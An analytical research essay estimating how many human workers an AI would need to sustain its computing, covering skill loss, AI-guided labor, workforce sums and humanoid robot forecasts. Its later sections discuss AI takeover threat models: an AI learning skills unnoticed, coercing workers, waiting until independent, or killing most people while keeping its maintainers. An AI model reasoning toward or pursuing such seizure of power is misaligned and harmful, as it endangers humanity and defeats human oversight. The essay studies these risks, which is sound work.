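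So the transfer worked, and it took about three and a half years from the arrival of the first recruits. The plant was still under construction for much of that time, so training may not be why it took that long. But TSMC's recruits could learn in a running fab from people who already did the job, and an AI rebuilding a lost industry would have neither. TSMC also has to repeat part of the training for each new generation of chips. It has been sending Arizona engineers to Taiwan in batches to learn newer production methods, according to Sohail in *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan*.

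### Relearning Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then closed and dismantled the production plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, decided to make it again to refurbish the W76 warhead. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to the GAO.

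NNSA expected to perfect the process in two years of test production. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and a crash program failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems cost $69 million.

The cause was that NNSA's new process, reconstructed from historical records, made a purer material than the old one. Fogbank needed an impurity to work properly, so the engineers had to change the process to put it back (The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory). Even the original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered. If so, keeping them on might have preserved the right process even though no one could explain it.

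NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. It says it had the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, and that losing experienced staff made them worse (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009)). The GAO's account partly supports this. The new plant opened a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. NNSA also stopped work at a pilot plant for lack of money. With better management, it might have found the problem in time.

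Fogbank is therefore evidence that a lost process can be recovered, but recovery took about eight years, even with weapons laboratories, a pilot plant and the rest of American industry available to help. An isolated workforce that had lost ten such processes at once would be in a much worse position.

### The Tasmania effect

Small populations may also lose skills they are still teaching. When Europeans arrived in Tasmania, its people had the simplest set of tools ever recorded in a living society, and archaeological finds suggest that their ancestors had more. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the island had too few people to maintain complex skills. *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010) brought this idea into the debate over Stross's essay.

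In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. But results vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner does better than the teacher. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one will be exceptional and the next generation can copy that person. The skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if it is nine times β.

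The evidence for this is disputed. Farrell noted that the argument seemed to rest more on modeling than on data. Comparisons of real societies have since produced conflicting results. Kline and Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, while Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted their tools better than population size did.

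Two of Farrell's commenters disagreed about whether the effect applies to a society with written records. One argued that people first built every machine without a manual, so they should be able to build it again with one. The other replied that the first builder had other experts and a working industry around them, and had only one new thing to work out. Fogbank fits both views, since the engineers succeeded, but with a great deal of help.

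Good instruction would reduce α, to which the model is very sensitive. In the harder example, halving α lowers the number of people needed from 4,500 to about 50. These values are only illustrations, and nobody has measured α for winding a transformer coil. The losses in Tasmania took thousands of years, so retirement is the more urgent problem for a campus that has to last a few decades.

### A camera and an earpiece

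An AI might not need to train people if it could tell them what to do at each step. It would have read every manual and could compare a machine's sensor readings with thousands of past faults. An untrained worker would wear a camera and an earpiece, and the AI would say which valve to close and how far to turn it.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts a period of "AI-directed human labour" before robots take over physical work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time, and AI would also plan the work of whole factories. This could raise physical output about tenfold, by the note's guess. Workers would become twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI had taken the office jobs.

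The last doubling comes from adding workers, so it wouldn't help an AI manage with fewer people. Without it, the same output would take about a sixth as many workers. The estimate is also based mostly on the gap between average and top performers who already know their jobs, so it may not apply to beginners who get AI instructions through an earpiece. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a beginner could restart a chiller or splice a high-voltage cable.

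### What trials have found

*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) tested AI guidance on short physical tasks, such as applying a tourniquet. On their first attempt, 70 percent of people succeeded with the AI's help and 20 percent without it. Guided attempts took 187 seconds on average, compared with 106 for unguided ones.

People who had used the AI on their first attempt usually succeeded afterward, even without help. Their success rate was 80 percent with the AI again, 75 percent with paper instructions, and 67 percent with no help. So they had learned something, and after one guided attempt the AI was hardly better than paper. Success rates such as 67 and 100 percent suggest that the groups were small, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

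*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a harder test, a randomized trial in which beginners did complex tasks in a real laboratory, some with access to AI models. Those with access needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cell cultures. But the trial also found that models' high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much they help in the laboratory. Beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and one that watches through a camera could detect some mistakes without being asked.

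Smart glasses are the obvious equipment for AI instruction. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that they are useful for teaching factory assembly work, but that tracking objects, preparing instructions and fitting the system into production are still difficult. Another survey, *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), argues that studies should separately test whether people can finish a task with the glasses, remember it later, apply it to a new case and do it unaided. If the AI is always available, workers only need to be able to finish the task with the glasses.

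AI help could also reduce the supply of experts, because system administrators have traditionally learned to handle difficult problems by fixing routine ones. Administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) said they use AI for routine scripts and troubleshooting, and increasingly check its output instead of working out solutions themselves.

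### Which skills an AI could supply

None of these trials covered a trade that takes years to learn, so the third column of the table is a judgment.

| Work | Training today | With AI guidance | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping server trays | Up to 12 weeks | Days | Handling coolant connectors |
| Control-room work | 1–3 years | None, if the AI does it | Operating switches by hand when controls fail |
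| Electrical and cooling repair | 4–5 years | 1–2 years | Brazing, high voltage, unfamiliar faults |
| Line work | 3–4 years | 1–2 years | Climbing and working safely at height |
| Winding large transformer coils | 1–3 years | 1–2 years | Hand skill, with weeks before a mistake shows |
| Tuning fab equipment | 6–18 months, after a degree | Uncertain | Settings and habits that nobody recorded |

AI guidance can replace knowledge more easily than manual skill. Much of a mechanic's training goes into recognizing faults and remembering how to fix them, and an AI could supply both. Making a brazed joint that holds takes practice, which an AI can't supply, though it should speed up learning by telling a welder when a joint is bad. Safety is another limit, because an error rate that is harmless when working on a server tray could kill someone working on a power line.

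An AI could help prevent gaps in the records by filming coil winders at work, logging every adjustment in a fab and asking engineers why they made it. Old production records can stay useful for decades, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still draws on those of the closed Rocky Flats weapons plant. But the AI would have to do this while the industry is still running, and the records would not have included Fogbank's impurity unless someone had thought to measure it.

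Shorter training would mainly reduce the number of trainees. If it took one year instead of four, the pool of 500 workers with 25-year careers would have about 22 people in training instead of 90, but it would still need 500 workers and 20 recruits a year. The AI could also do most of the teaching, which matters because CSIS considers the lack of instructors perhaps the tightest limit on training more electricians, who can earn far more in the field than by teaching.

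An AI that directs untrained people also has to be running when they need it. If the campus lost power and the AI had no copy elsewhere, the crew would have to restart the generators and chillers without its instructions. At least a few people on every shift would have to know how to do that without the AI.

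## What total do the figures add up to?

Keeping the reference campus running takes roughly 90 to 1,100 core workers for a few weeks, 330 to 1,900 for several years, and 39,000 to 166,000 indefinitely if the campus has to support its own factories. Including support workers roughly doubles each figure. All the AI computing in use today draws about 60 times as much power as the campus, but maintaining it would take only about one and a half times as many core workers as the one isolated campus.

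### One campus, three horizons

These totals are original estimates, not published figures. The table adds up the low and high headcounts for each layer.

| Layer | Weeks, low | Weeks, high | Years, low | Years, high | Indefinite, low | Indefinite, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center and cooling | 24 | 600 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Gas power plant | 8 | 90 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
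| Gas supply | 55 | 220 | 125 | 370 | 125 | 370 |
| Power lines and data links | 5 | 210 | 5 | 350 | 5 | 350 |
| Transformers, switchgear and cooling machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Chips and servers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37,000 | 160,000 |
| Core workforce | 92 | 1,120 | 330 | 1,870 | 39,330 | 165,870 |
| Core and support workforce | 184 | 2,240 | 660 | 3,740 | 78,660 | 331,740 |

The sums rest on these assumptions:

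- The campus runs on gas. In the low columns the power plant stands next to the data center, and in the high columns the grid delivers the power.
- For a few weeks, the low figures have operators working 12 hours a day with no days off while the gas crews stop drilling. The high figures keep 60 percent of the normal staff, as Con Edison did for 26 days.
- For operation over years, the campus already has its spare parts, and its computing capacity may shrink as chips fail.
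- For indefinite operation, capacity stays constant but doesn't grow, and the campus is its factories' only customer.
- Each core worker depends on one support worker.
- The sums leave out trainees, who would add 20 to 40 percent in trades that take four years to learn.

The first two columns cover about a month. Over three months, with the rest days that US reactor rules required in 2020, the low figure rises from 92 to 100. The high figure rises to about 1,400 if a plant can do without only a quarter of its staff for that long. A support multiplier of 2 is high for a few weeks, since a crew with stored food needs little support beyond cooks and cleaners.

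The total rises most when the factories lose their other customers. If the campus could buy from today's factories, its share of equipment and chip manufacturing would take only about 550 to 1,600 people, assuming the chips last six years. The whole core workforce would then be about 880 to 3,500. The campus needs more than 40 times as many people when it has to keep the factories going by itself.

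### Fixed and proportional labor

Operating labor grows with the size of the AI, while the factories need nearly their full crews even for one campus and don't have to hire until their capacity is full. The total number of workers, N, is therefore

N = m[pG + max(E, eG) + max(C, cG)].

Here G is the number of gigawatts, and p is the number of people who run and fuel each one, from 330 to 1,870. E is the smallest workforce that can make the heavy equipment, and e is the labor that each gigawatt's replacements require. C and c are the same quantities for chips, and m is the support multiplier. "Max" means the larger of the two numbers.

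If chips last six years, the chip industry needs 500 to 1,500 people per gigawatt (c), and the smallest chip industry has 37,000 to 160,000 people (C). That industry could maintain about 74 to 107 gigawatts (C divided by c) before it needed more workers. The heavy equipment industry would need more workers above around 43 gigawatts.

### How much power all AI computing draws

Estimates of AI's power demand measure different things. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold through the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, nearly as much as New York State's peak demand. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. This multiplier is uncertain, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives roughly 2, which would lower the total to 24 gigawatts.

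According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capacity of data centers designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. At that rate, capacity doubles about every 11 months, so 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would have grown to nearly 60 by now.

Two market researchers' forecasts for 2026 fit this. TrendForce forecasts worldwide data center demand of 161 gigawatts, with AI servers accounting for 33.4 percent, or 54 gigawatts, as reported in Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026). Gartner (2026) expects a total of 132 gigawatts, with AI servers using 47 percent of server electricity. If AI also accounts for 47 percent of cooling and other infrastructure, its total is about 62 gigawatts.

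Counting chips gives almost the same total. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times article from July 2026 that put the number of AI chips in data centers at about 20 million. Those chips would draw about 60 gigawatts at the reference campus's rate of 330,000 chips per gigawatt. Many of them are older or smaller and draw less, but companies have installed more chips since July.

Sixty gigawatts is therefore a reasonable round estimate, with a likely range of 50 to 70. It describes capacity, which matters more for staffing than average use does. By Gartner's figures, AI's average use is only about 30 gigawatts.

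Large sites may make up much of the total. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, though some of that is probably still under construction.

### From one campus to all AI

The table applies the formula to three sizes, before adding support workers. The middle row is OpenAI's entire computing fleet at the end of 2025, which drew 1.9 gigawatts according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

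| Scale | Operation and fuel | Heavy equipment | Chips and servers | Core workforce | Core workers per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference campus, 1 GW | 330–1,870 | 2,000–4,000 | 37,000–160,000 | 39,000–166,000 | 39,000–166,000 |
| OpenAI's fleet, 1.9 GW | 630–3,550 | 2,000–4,000 | 37,000–160,000 | 40,000–168,000 | 21,000–88,000 |
| All AI, 60 GW | 19,800–112,000 | 2,800–5,500 | 37,000–160,000 | 60,000–278,000 | 1,000–4,600 |

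Maintaining all of today's AI computing would take about 120,000 to 560,000 people, including support workers. An AI that kept only 1 of every 60 gigawatts would still need more than half of them. Shrinking is therefore a poor way for an AI to reduce its dependence on people, unless it also stops making new chips.

The fabs' part of this estimate may be low. McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) projects that 2.9 million wafers a year of new US capacity will require 107,000 full-time equivalents, or 37 per 1,000 wafers. Replacing all AI chips every six years would take about 765,000 processor and memory wafers a year, which at that rate would require 28,000 people. The smallest chip industry has only 6,000 to 16,000 people in its two fabs. But McKinsey's figure includes the crews who build the fabs, and existing fabs don't need them.

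Far more people work on AI hardware today than maintenance alone would require, because most new chips add capacity rather than replace old ones. If 20 million chips last six years, about 3.3 million need replacing each year. The New York Times article projected that the total would double roughly every nine months, which would add about 30 million chips in a year. Replacements would then be about a tenth of production.

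The fixed workforce will also matter less as AI grows. At current growth rates, AI computing would pass 74 gigawatts in about three months and 107 gigawatts within ten months. Beyond that, even the smallest chip industry would have to hire in proportion to the computing it maintained.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a middle value for each layer. This value is the square root of the product of the layer's low and high figures, which suits ranges where the high figure is several times the low one. All the totals include support workers.

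| Assumption changed | One isolated campus | All AI, 60 GW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000 | 250,000 |
| Support multiplier from 1.2 to 5 | 100,000–400,000 | 150,000–620,000 |
| Smallest chip industry from 37,000 to 160,000 | 80,000–330,000 | 200,000–420,000 |
| Accelerator life from 15 years down to 3 | 160,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Nuclear power instead of gas | 160,000 | 310,000 |

The support multiplier affects the total most, although for a single campus the size of the chip industry matters almost as much. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) cites an estimate that each US semiconductor job creates 5.7 others, which gives an even higher multiplier of 6.7. But like the published multipliers for data centers, that figure counts many suppliers who are already in the core workforce.

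Today's semiconductor workforce gives a rough ceiling for the chip industry. Evertiq's *One in a million people used to be our greatest strength* (2025), an essay by a supply chain analyst, puts the core industry at nearly 1 million people. Karsten and Koslosky's figures lead to a higher estimate. In 2023 the United States had 236,000 workers in chip fabrication or in making the machines for it, and 12 percent of the world's activity in the main stage of fabrication. Dividing 236,000 by 12 percent gives about 2 million people worldwide, which is probably too high because the United States makes much more than 12 percent of the machines.

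The smallest chip industry would thus have 4 to 16 percent as many people as today's industry, which has a million. If the whole industry were needed, the total with support would rise to about 2 million for one campus and only slightly more for all AI.

The much-debated lifetime of accelerators makes no difference to an isolated campus, because its fabs would be mostly idle anyway. For a campus that buys from a shared industry, shortening the lifetime from 15 years to 3 roughly doubles the core workforce, from 580–2,600 people to 1,400–5,000.

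For operation from spares, the total depends most on the size of the data center's own crew. The middle estimate is 730 core workers in all, but the total would be about 490 with a data center crew of 150 and about 1,340 with a crew of 1,000. Using nuclear power with stockpiled fuel would raise the middle estimate to about 1,060. Using solar panels and batteries would barely change it, because their larger crew would replace the gas workers.

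### Stross's 100 million

In 2010 Charles Stross estimated that it took between 100 million and 1 billion people to maintain, though not necessarily extend, the level of technology current at the time. The upper bound was roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which supplied nearly everything a modern economy needed.

His lower bound is a judgment based on the number of specialties. He guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that designing and building a space suit takes hundreds or even thousands of people. In the essay, excerpted by Equitable Growth, he also argued that modern machines can't easily be simplified. The crew of an early 19th-century sailing ship could maintain it with tools they carried aboard, but nobody can maintain an airliner that way.

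In Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, the economist Tyler Cowen made a "seat-of-the-pants" estimate that if the world had only 1 billion people, mostly in rich countries, they would be about 15 percent poorer. Even very poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports. If the smaller world kept today's proportions of rich and poor, Cowen thought it would need far more than 1 billion people. His estimate concerns living standards, so it doesn't show that a smaller population would lose any technology.

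The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), points out in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplied itself with nearly everything except some raw materials in the second half of the 20th century. Its population did not reach 1 billion until 1980. He also estimates that about 600 million people could support the present US economy: 400 million Americans, 100 million foreign workers who make goods for them, and 100 million who supply those workers. The US population is closer to 340 million, which would lower the total to about 540 million.

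Quiggin's argument shows that a billion people are enough, but not that they are necessary. It is also weaker for chips than for most goods, because OECD countries in 1980 didn't make anything like today's accelerators, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, has never been a member.

Some readers of these debates made much lower guesses, though no commenter cited here showed a calculation. One of Quiggin's commenters thought that 500,000 to 1 million people could sustain an advanced civilization with the right automation and small-scale factories. A commenter on Farrell's post put the number below 1,000, about the size of a small university's engineering and mathematics staff. Another replied that a decent car industry alone takes at least tens of millions to support.

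### Why a computing base needs fewer people

Stross and Quiggin count everyone, including children and retired people, while the sums for AI count only workers. If the total population is twice the number of workers, the 79,000 to 332,000 workers needed for an isolated campus belong to a population of about 160,000 to 660,000. Stross's lower bound is 150 to 630 times as large.

Most of that gap comes from the number of different things a civilization makes. A population of 100 million has about 50 million workers, so half a million aviation specialists would be 1 percent of them. Stross's civilization could staff a hundred industries of that size, including cars, phones, films and weapons. Each has its own designers, factories and suppliers, and needs a minimum number of people however few customers it has.

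An AI whose only goal is to keep computing could drop most of those industries. It would need trucks but no passenger jets, and one kind of accelerator instead of a new phone every year. A single industry as large as Stross's figure for aviation, 500,000 workers, would exceed the whole estimate for an isolated campus, so the two estimates are compatible as long as the AI can do without nearly everything else.

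### What the lower figure leaves out

That condition may not hold. The 39,000 core workers in the low estimate don't include miners, steelworkers or anyone who makes plastics, bearings, drill pipe or trucks. They also don't include the makers of gas turbines, although a gas-fired campus can't run indefinitely without new ones. The estimate includes one fab for processors and one for memory, but the power supplies, pumps and fab machines all contain other chips, such as sensors and voltage regulators. If ten missing industries each needed 5,000 people, the low estimate would more than double, to 89,000, not counting those industries' own suppliers.

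These omissions could explain part of the gap between this sum and the tens of millions of people that Timothy B. Lee thinks an AI-run society would need. Lee also points out in Cotra and Lee that the work is scattered, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of tasks that machines can't do, that person has to be in Chile. The formula could therefore give too low a total, because it counts hours of labor and one worker can't split each day among ten distant mines.

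Lee's other reason is tacit knowledge. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. A chip industry of 37,000 people would work only if those people already had this knowledge, and it would have hardly anyone to replace those who retired or fell ill.

The support workforce has a minimum size too. A commenter on Farrell's post estimated that it takes about 2 million people to support a modern medical school, at least three times the population needed to support an isolated campus. That estimate may be too high. At the usual two to four doctors per 1,000 people, the campus's population would have between 300 and 2,700 doctors. If doctors worked for 30 years, the population would have to train 10 to 90 a year, and 90 is enough for a small medical school.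 But surgeons would rarely see unusual cases, and the same population would also need factories for drugs, tractors and fertilizer.

Babelniche's *The Population of Space* (2010), a reply to Stross, notes that North Korea and Cuba struggle to support a modern economy with 10 to 20 million people. Both have also had decades of sanctions and central planning, so their troubles may have little to do with population.

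The low total assumes that every layer is lean at the same time. Each low figure might be achievable by itself, but if all the crews were that small, they would have nobody to lend one another after a storm or an epidemic. Errors in the other layers hardly affect the total for indefinite operation, because the chip industry is so much larger. But the total for operation from spares is only 330, so one bad guess about a single crew could change it by half.

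## Could an AI manage with a small human workforce?

In terms of numbers alone, an AI could probably manage with a small human workforce. If it only had to keep the reference campus going from spares for some years, it would need roughly 700 to 3,700 people, including support workers. Capable robots might one day reduce the workforce needed even for indefinite operation to tens of thousands of people. But surviving the loss of everyone else is much harder, because the right people would have to be alive, at their posts, supplied and willing to work.

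### Why killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied that the AI would then probably lose too, because people run its power plants, replace its broken parts and know how to make new GPUs.

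An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying, and that even robots with perfect hands would still have to learn each skill. If the AI practiced by running a chip factory or a power grid, people would notice that far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. AI Impacts grants that the AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. But it thinks getting help from all the necessary people, spread around the world, would be much harder than getting help from a small group of the AI's choosing.

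An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, though some humans do commit murder-suicide.

The answer about practice is the weakest of these. Companies want to automate fabs and power plants, so an AI could learn many of the skills in ordinary paid work without alarming anyone. The answer about persuasion depends on how many people the AI needs, and AI Impacts gives no number. One reader complained that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side. They agreed that the AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

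Readers of the same LessWrong post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI), raised other possibilities. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent of humans. Another expected the cheapest and fastest route to independence to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. A third imagined a reckless AI that seizes computing and power without thinking ahead, then needs maintenance when nobody is left to do it. Dependence on human workers would therefore give an AI a reason to wait only if it planned ahead.

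RAND, a US think tank, also treats dependence on people as an obstacle. Its report on extinction risk lists the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to be a true extinction threat, according to The Sociable. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry. That seems right as long as people couldn't take control back, so dependence may only postpone the danger.

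An AI that depends on people also has a reason to keep only the people it depends on. Maintaining all of today's AI computing would take up to 560,000 workers by the summed estimate, or about 1.1 million people including their dependents, which is roughly one person in 7,000. Even if the true figure were 50 million, it would be less than 1 percent of humanity. The AI Impacts argument therefore implies that it would be irrational for an AI with long-term goals to kill everyone early, but it does not rule out the deaths of most people.

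### Cotra's thousands and Lee's tens of millions

Cotra and Lee's main disagreements include how many people would have to remain. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of humans and millions of robots could sustain an AI civilization of reasonable size. The humans would do leftover jobs, like the workers in almost fully automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Lee thinks it would take far more humans, perhaps tens of millions, though he says he doesn't know the exact number. Mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fiber and crawling through tight spaces to connect it are spread all over the world, and somebody has to be nearby to do them.

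They also disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the bodies of today's humanoid robots are good enough but their AI isn't. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which have to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. He worries even more about repairs, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a person who can work for decades.

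Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunch. Six years ago the robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that thin profit margins were part of the reason. If so, the example is less relevant to an AI that needs robots to survive and can accept a loss. The AI would still face the engineering and repair work that also slowed Starship.

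Their timelines for complete self-sufficiency are far apart:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10–20% |

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 at 2.5 percent. A later post explains why physical work might be automated soon after AI research. Cotra expects AI research to be automated first and to produce systems that learn new skills, including operating robots, from far less data. The main remaining tasks would then be to make enough robots and put AI to work in enough places. She also thinks an AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines based on biology.

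The gap is smaller for an AI that keeps some human workers. Lee thinks AI could run a society a decade or more before robots could do everything, by directing humans through cameras and earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

### Testing both numbers

Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of the work in many jobs. The core workforce for all of today's AI computing is 60,000 to 278,000 people, so the remaining 1 to 5 percent would occupy about 600 to 14,000 people. Lee's own rate of automation therefore leads to roughly Cotra's number, if the remaining work can be combined into full-time jobs.

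Suppose the supply chain has 10,000 to 50,000 sites that still need a person. This range is a guess, but ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers. Staffing a site around the clock takes about five people, so the total would be 50,000 to 250,000. If the work can wait for a weekly visit, as at small hydro plants, one traveling worker can look after about two sites, and the total falls to roughly 5,000 to 25,000. To need even 10 million people, the chain would have to include 2 million sites staffed around the clock.

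Tens of millions of people seems too many for an AI that only wants to keep computing. It is easier to believe for the modern civilization Lee has in mind, which makes many different products. The summed estimate leaves out mines, steelworks and other basic industries, so the true number probably lies between the two estimates. For an AI with very good robots, it looks closer to Cotra's.

The robots would also have to be reliable. If each of a million robots broke down once a year and took a person 20 hours to fix, repairs alone would require 11,000 full-time workers. If the robots broke down every week, as in Lee's example, repairs would require nearly 600,000 workers. "Thousands of humans" would therefore be enough only if the robots ran for years without trouble or did most of the repairs on one another.

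Making replacements takes people too. If a million robots each last five years, factories have to build 200,000 a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run factories making 10 million humanoids a year. At that rate, 200,000 robots would take 800 to 2,400 workers, not counting those who make the motors and other parts. RoboFab, a much smaller US factory, plans to have 500 staff and make up to 10,000 robots a year. At its rate, 200,000 robots would take at least 10,000 workers.

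Cotra and Lee both guess that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. This doesn't directly conflict with the summed estimate, because their guess is about the economy as it is, while the summed estimate assumes lean crews and no growth.

### Using human infrastructure until something better comes along

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think an AI wouldn't need its own civilization at the start. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on their If Anyone Builds It website, guesses that an AI could "piggyback" on human infrastructure until it developed something better. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology. The page argues that humans built an industrial civilization from nothing, so a superintelligence that starts with all our machines should find it easier.

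This is a good answer to the claim that an AI must build a chip industry before it can be dangerous. But it doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because human infrastructure includes the people who run it. An AI that relied on that infrastructure would have to leave those people alive and working until the replacement was ready. While the economy ran normally, the AI wouldn't need to recruit or threaten anyone, because people already maintain data centers for pay.

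How many people the AI needs then depends on how long the replacement takes. If it takes a few years, or even ten, the AI can let its fabs close and needs only the much smaller workforce required to run on spare parts. If it takes 50 years, the AI needs the whole chip industry, or something like the scavenging robots that Steven Byrnes imagined. The page doesn't estimate the time, and its comparison with early humans doesn't help, since their bootstrapping took many thousands of years.

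### When could robots match the core workforce?

Robots could outnumber the whole core workforce by 2028. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while Fortune (2026) reports that just over 13,000 were shipped. Production has since grown fast. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year's first nine months.

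Together with the 2025 robots, that makes about 54,000, already more than the low estimate of 39,000 core workers for one isolated campus. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about 70,000 by the end of the year.

The table projects this total in two ways. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots a year by 2030. Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If robots suddenly became much more useful and demand surged, they think 1.5 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. The projections assume steady percentage growth between these points and ignore robots that wear out.

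| End of year | Humanoids made since 2025, IDC's forecast | Humanoids made since 2025, surge in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 2027 | 165,000 | 190,000 |
| 2028 | 330,000 | 480,000 |
| 2029 | 620,000 | 1 million |
| 2030 | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |

During 2028, both projections pass the high estimate of 278,000 core workers for all AI computing, but they reach Cotra's "millions" only around 2030 or later. A robot that works 84 hours a week at half a person's speed does as much as a person would in 42 hours. That is slightly more than an employee averages after leave and sickness, so one robot per worker is a fair comparison.

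Growth could be faster. Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, and if each kind of robot's trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this speculative because the trend started from so few robots. The supply of parts would also limit growth. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's current output of some types is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West.

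### Why the number of robots says little about ability

Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the high estimate of the core workforce.

Humanoids are more versatile, but Denain and Rivière write that most current ones can't do much useful work and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. IDC found that more than 85 percent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehousing and logistics for 5 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Eastmoney attributes most of the third quarter's growth to robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places.

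TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a different count, with over 70 percent of the robots in industrial and commercial uses. "Commercial" may include the same shops and shows, which would explain much of the difference. None of these figures measures how many robots could restart a chiller or splice a cable.

More dexterous robot hands would need more of the scarce parts. The design that Denain and Rivière used for their estimates lacks very dexterous hands, while Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other makers followed Tesla, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and suppliers might struggle to make enough of the tiny ones for fingers. But good software can compensate for simple hardware. The company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Lee also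 suggests that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

How much an AI needs people depends less on the number of robots than on the share of a mechanic's or line worker's tasks the robots can finish without help. A robot that can do 90 percent of a repair still needs a person to come and finish it.

### Surviving the loss of everyone else

Suppose an AI needed only 100,000 people. That wouldn't mean that it could survive a catastrophe that left 100,000 people alive.

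The survivors would have to include people with every essential skill. If a supply chain had 100 rare specialties with 20 experts each worldwide, and a disaster spared one person in ten at random, the chance that every specialty kept at least one expert would be less than 1 in 400,000. With 100 experts in each specialty, the chance would be above 99 percent, and about ten experts per specialty would survive on average. Common trades would therefore survive, but the rarest chipmaking skills might not, and a single remaining expert could not do the work of a crew.

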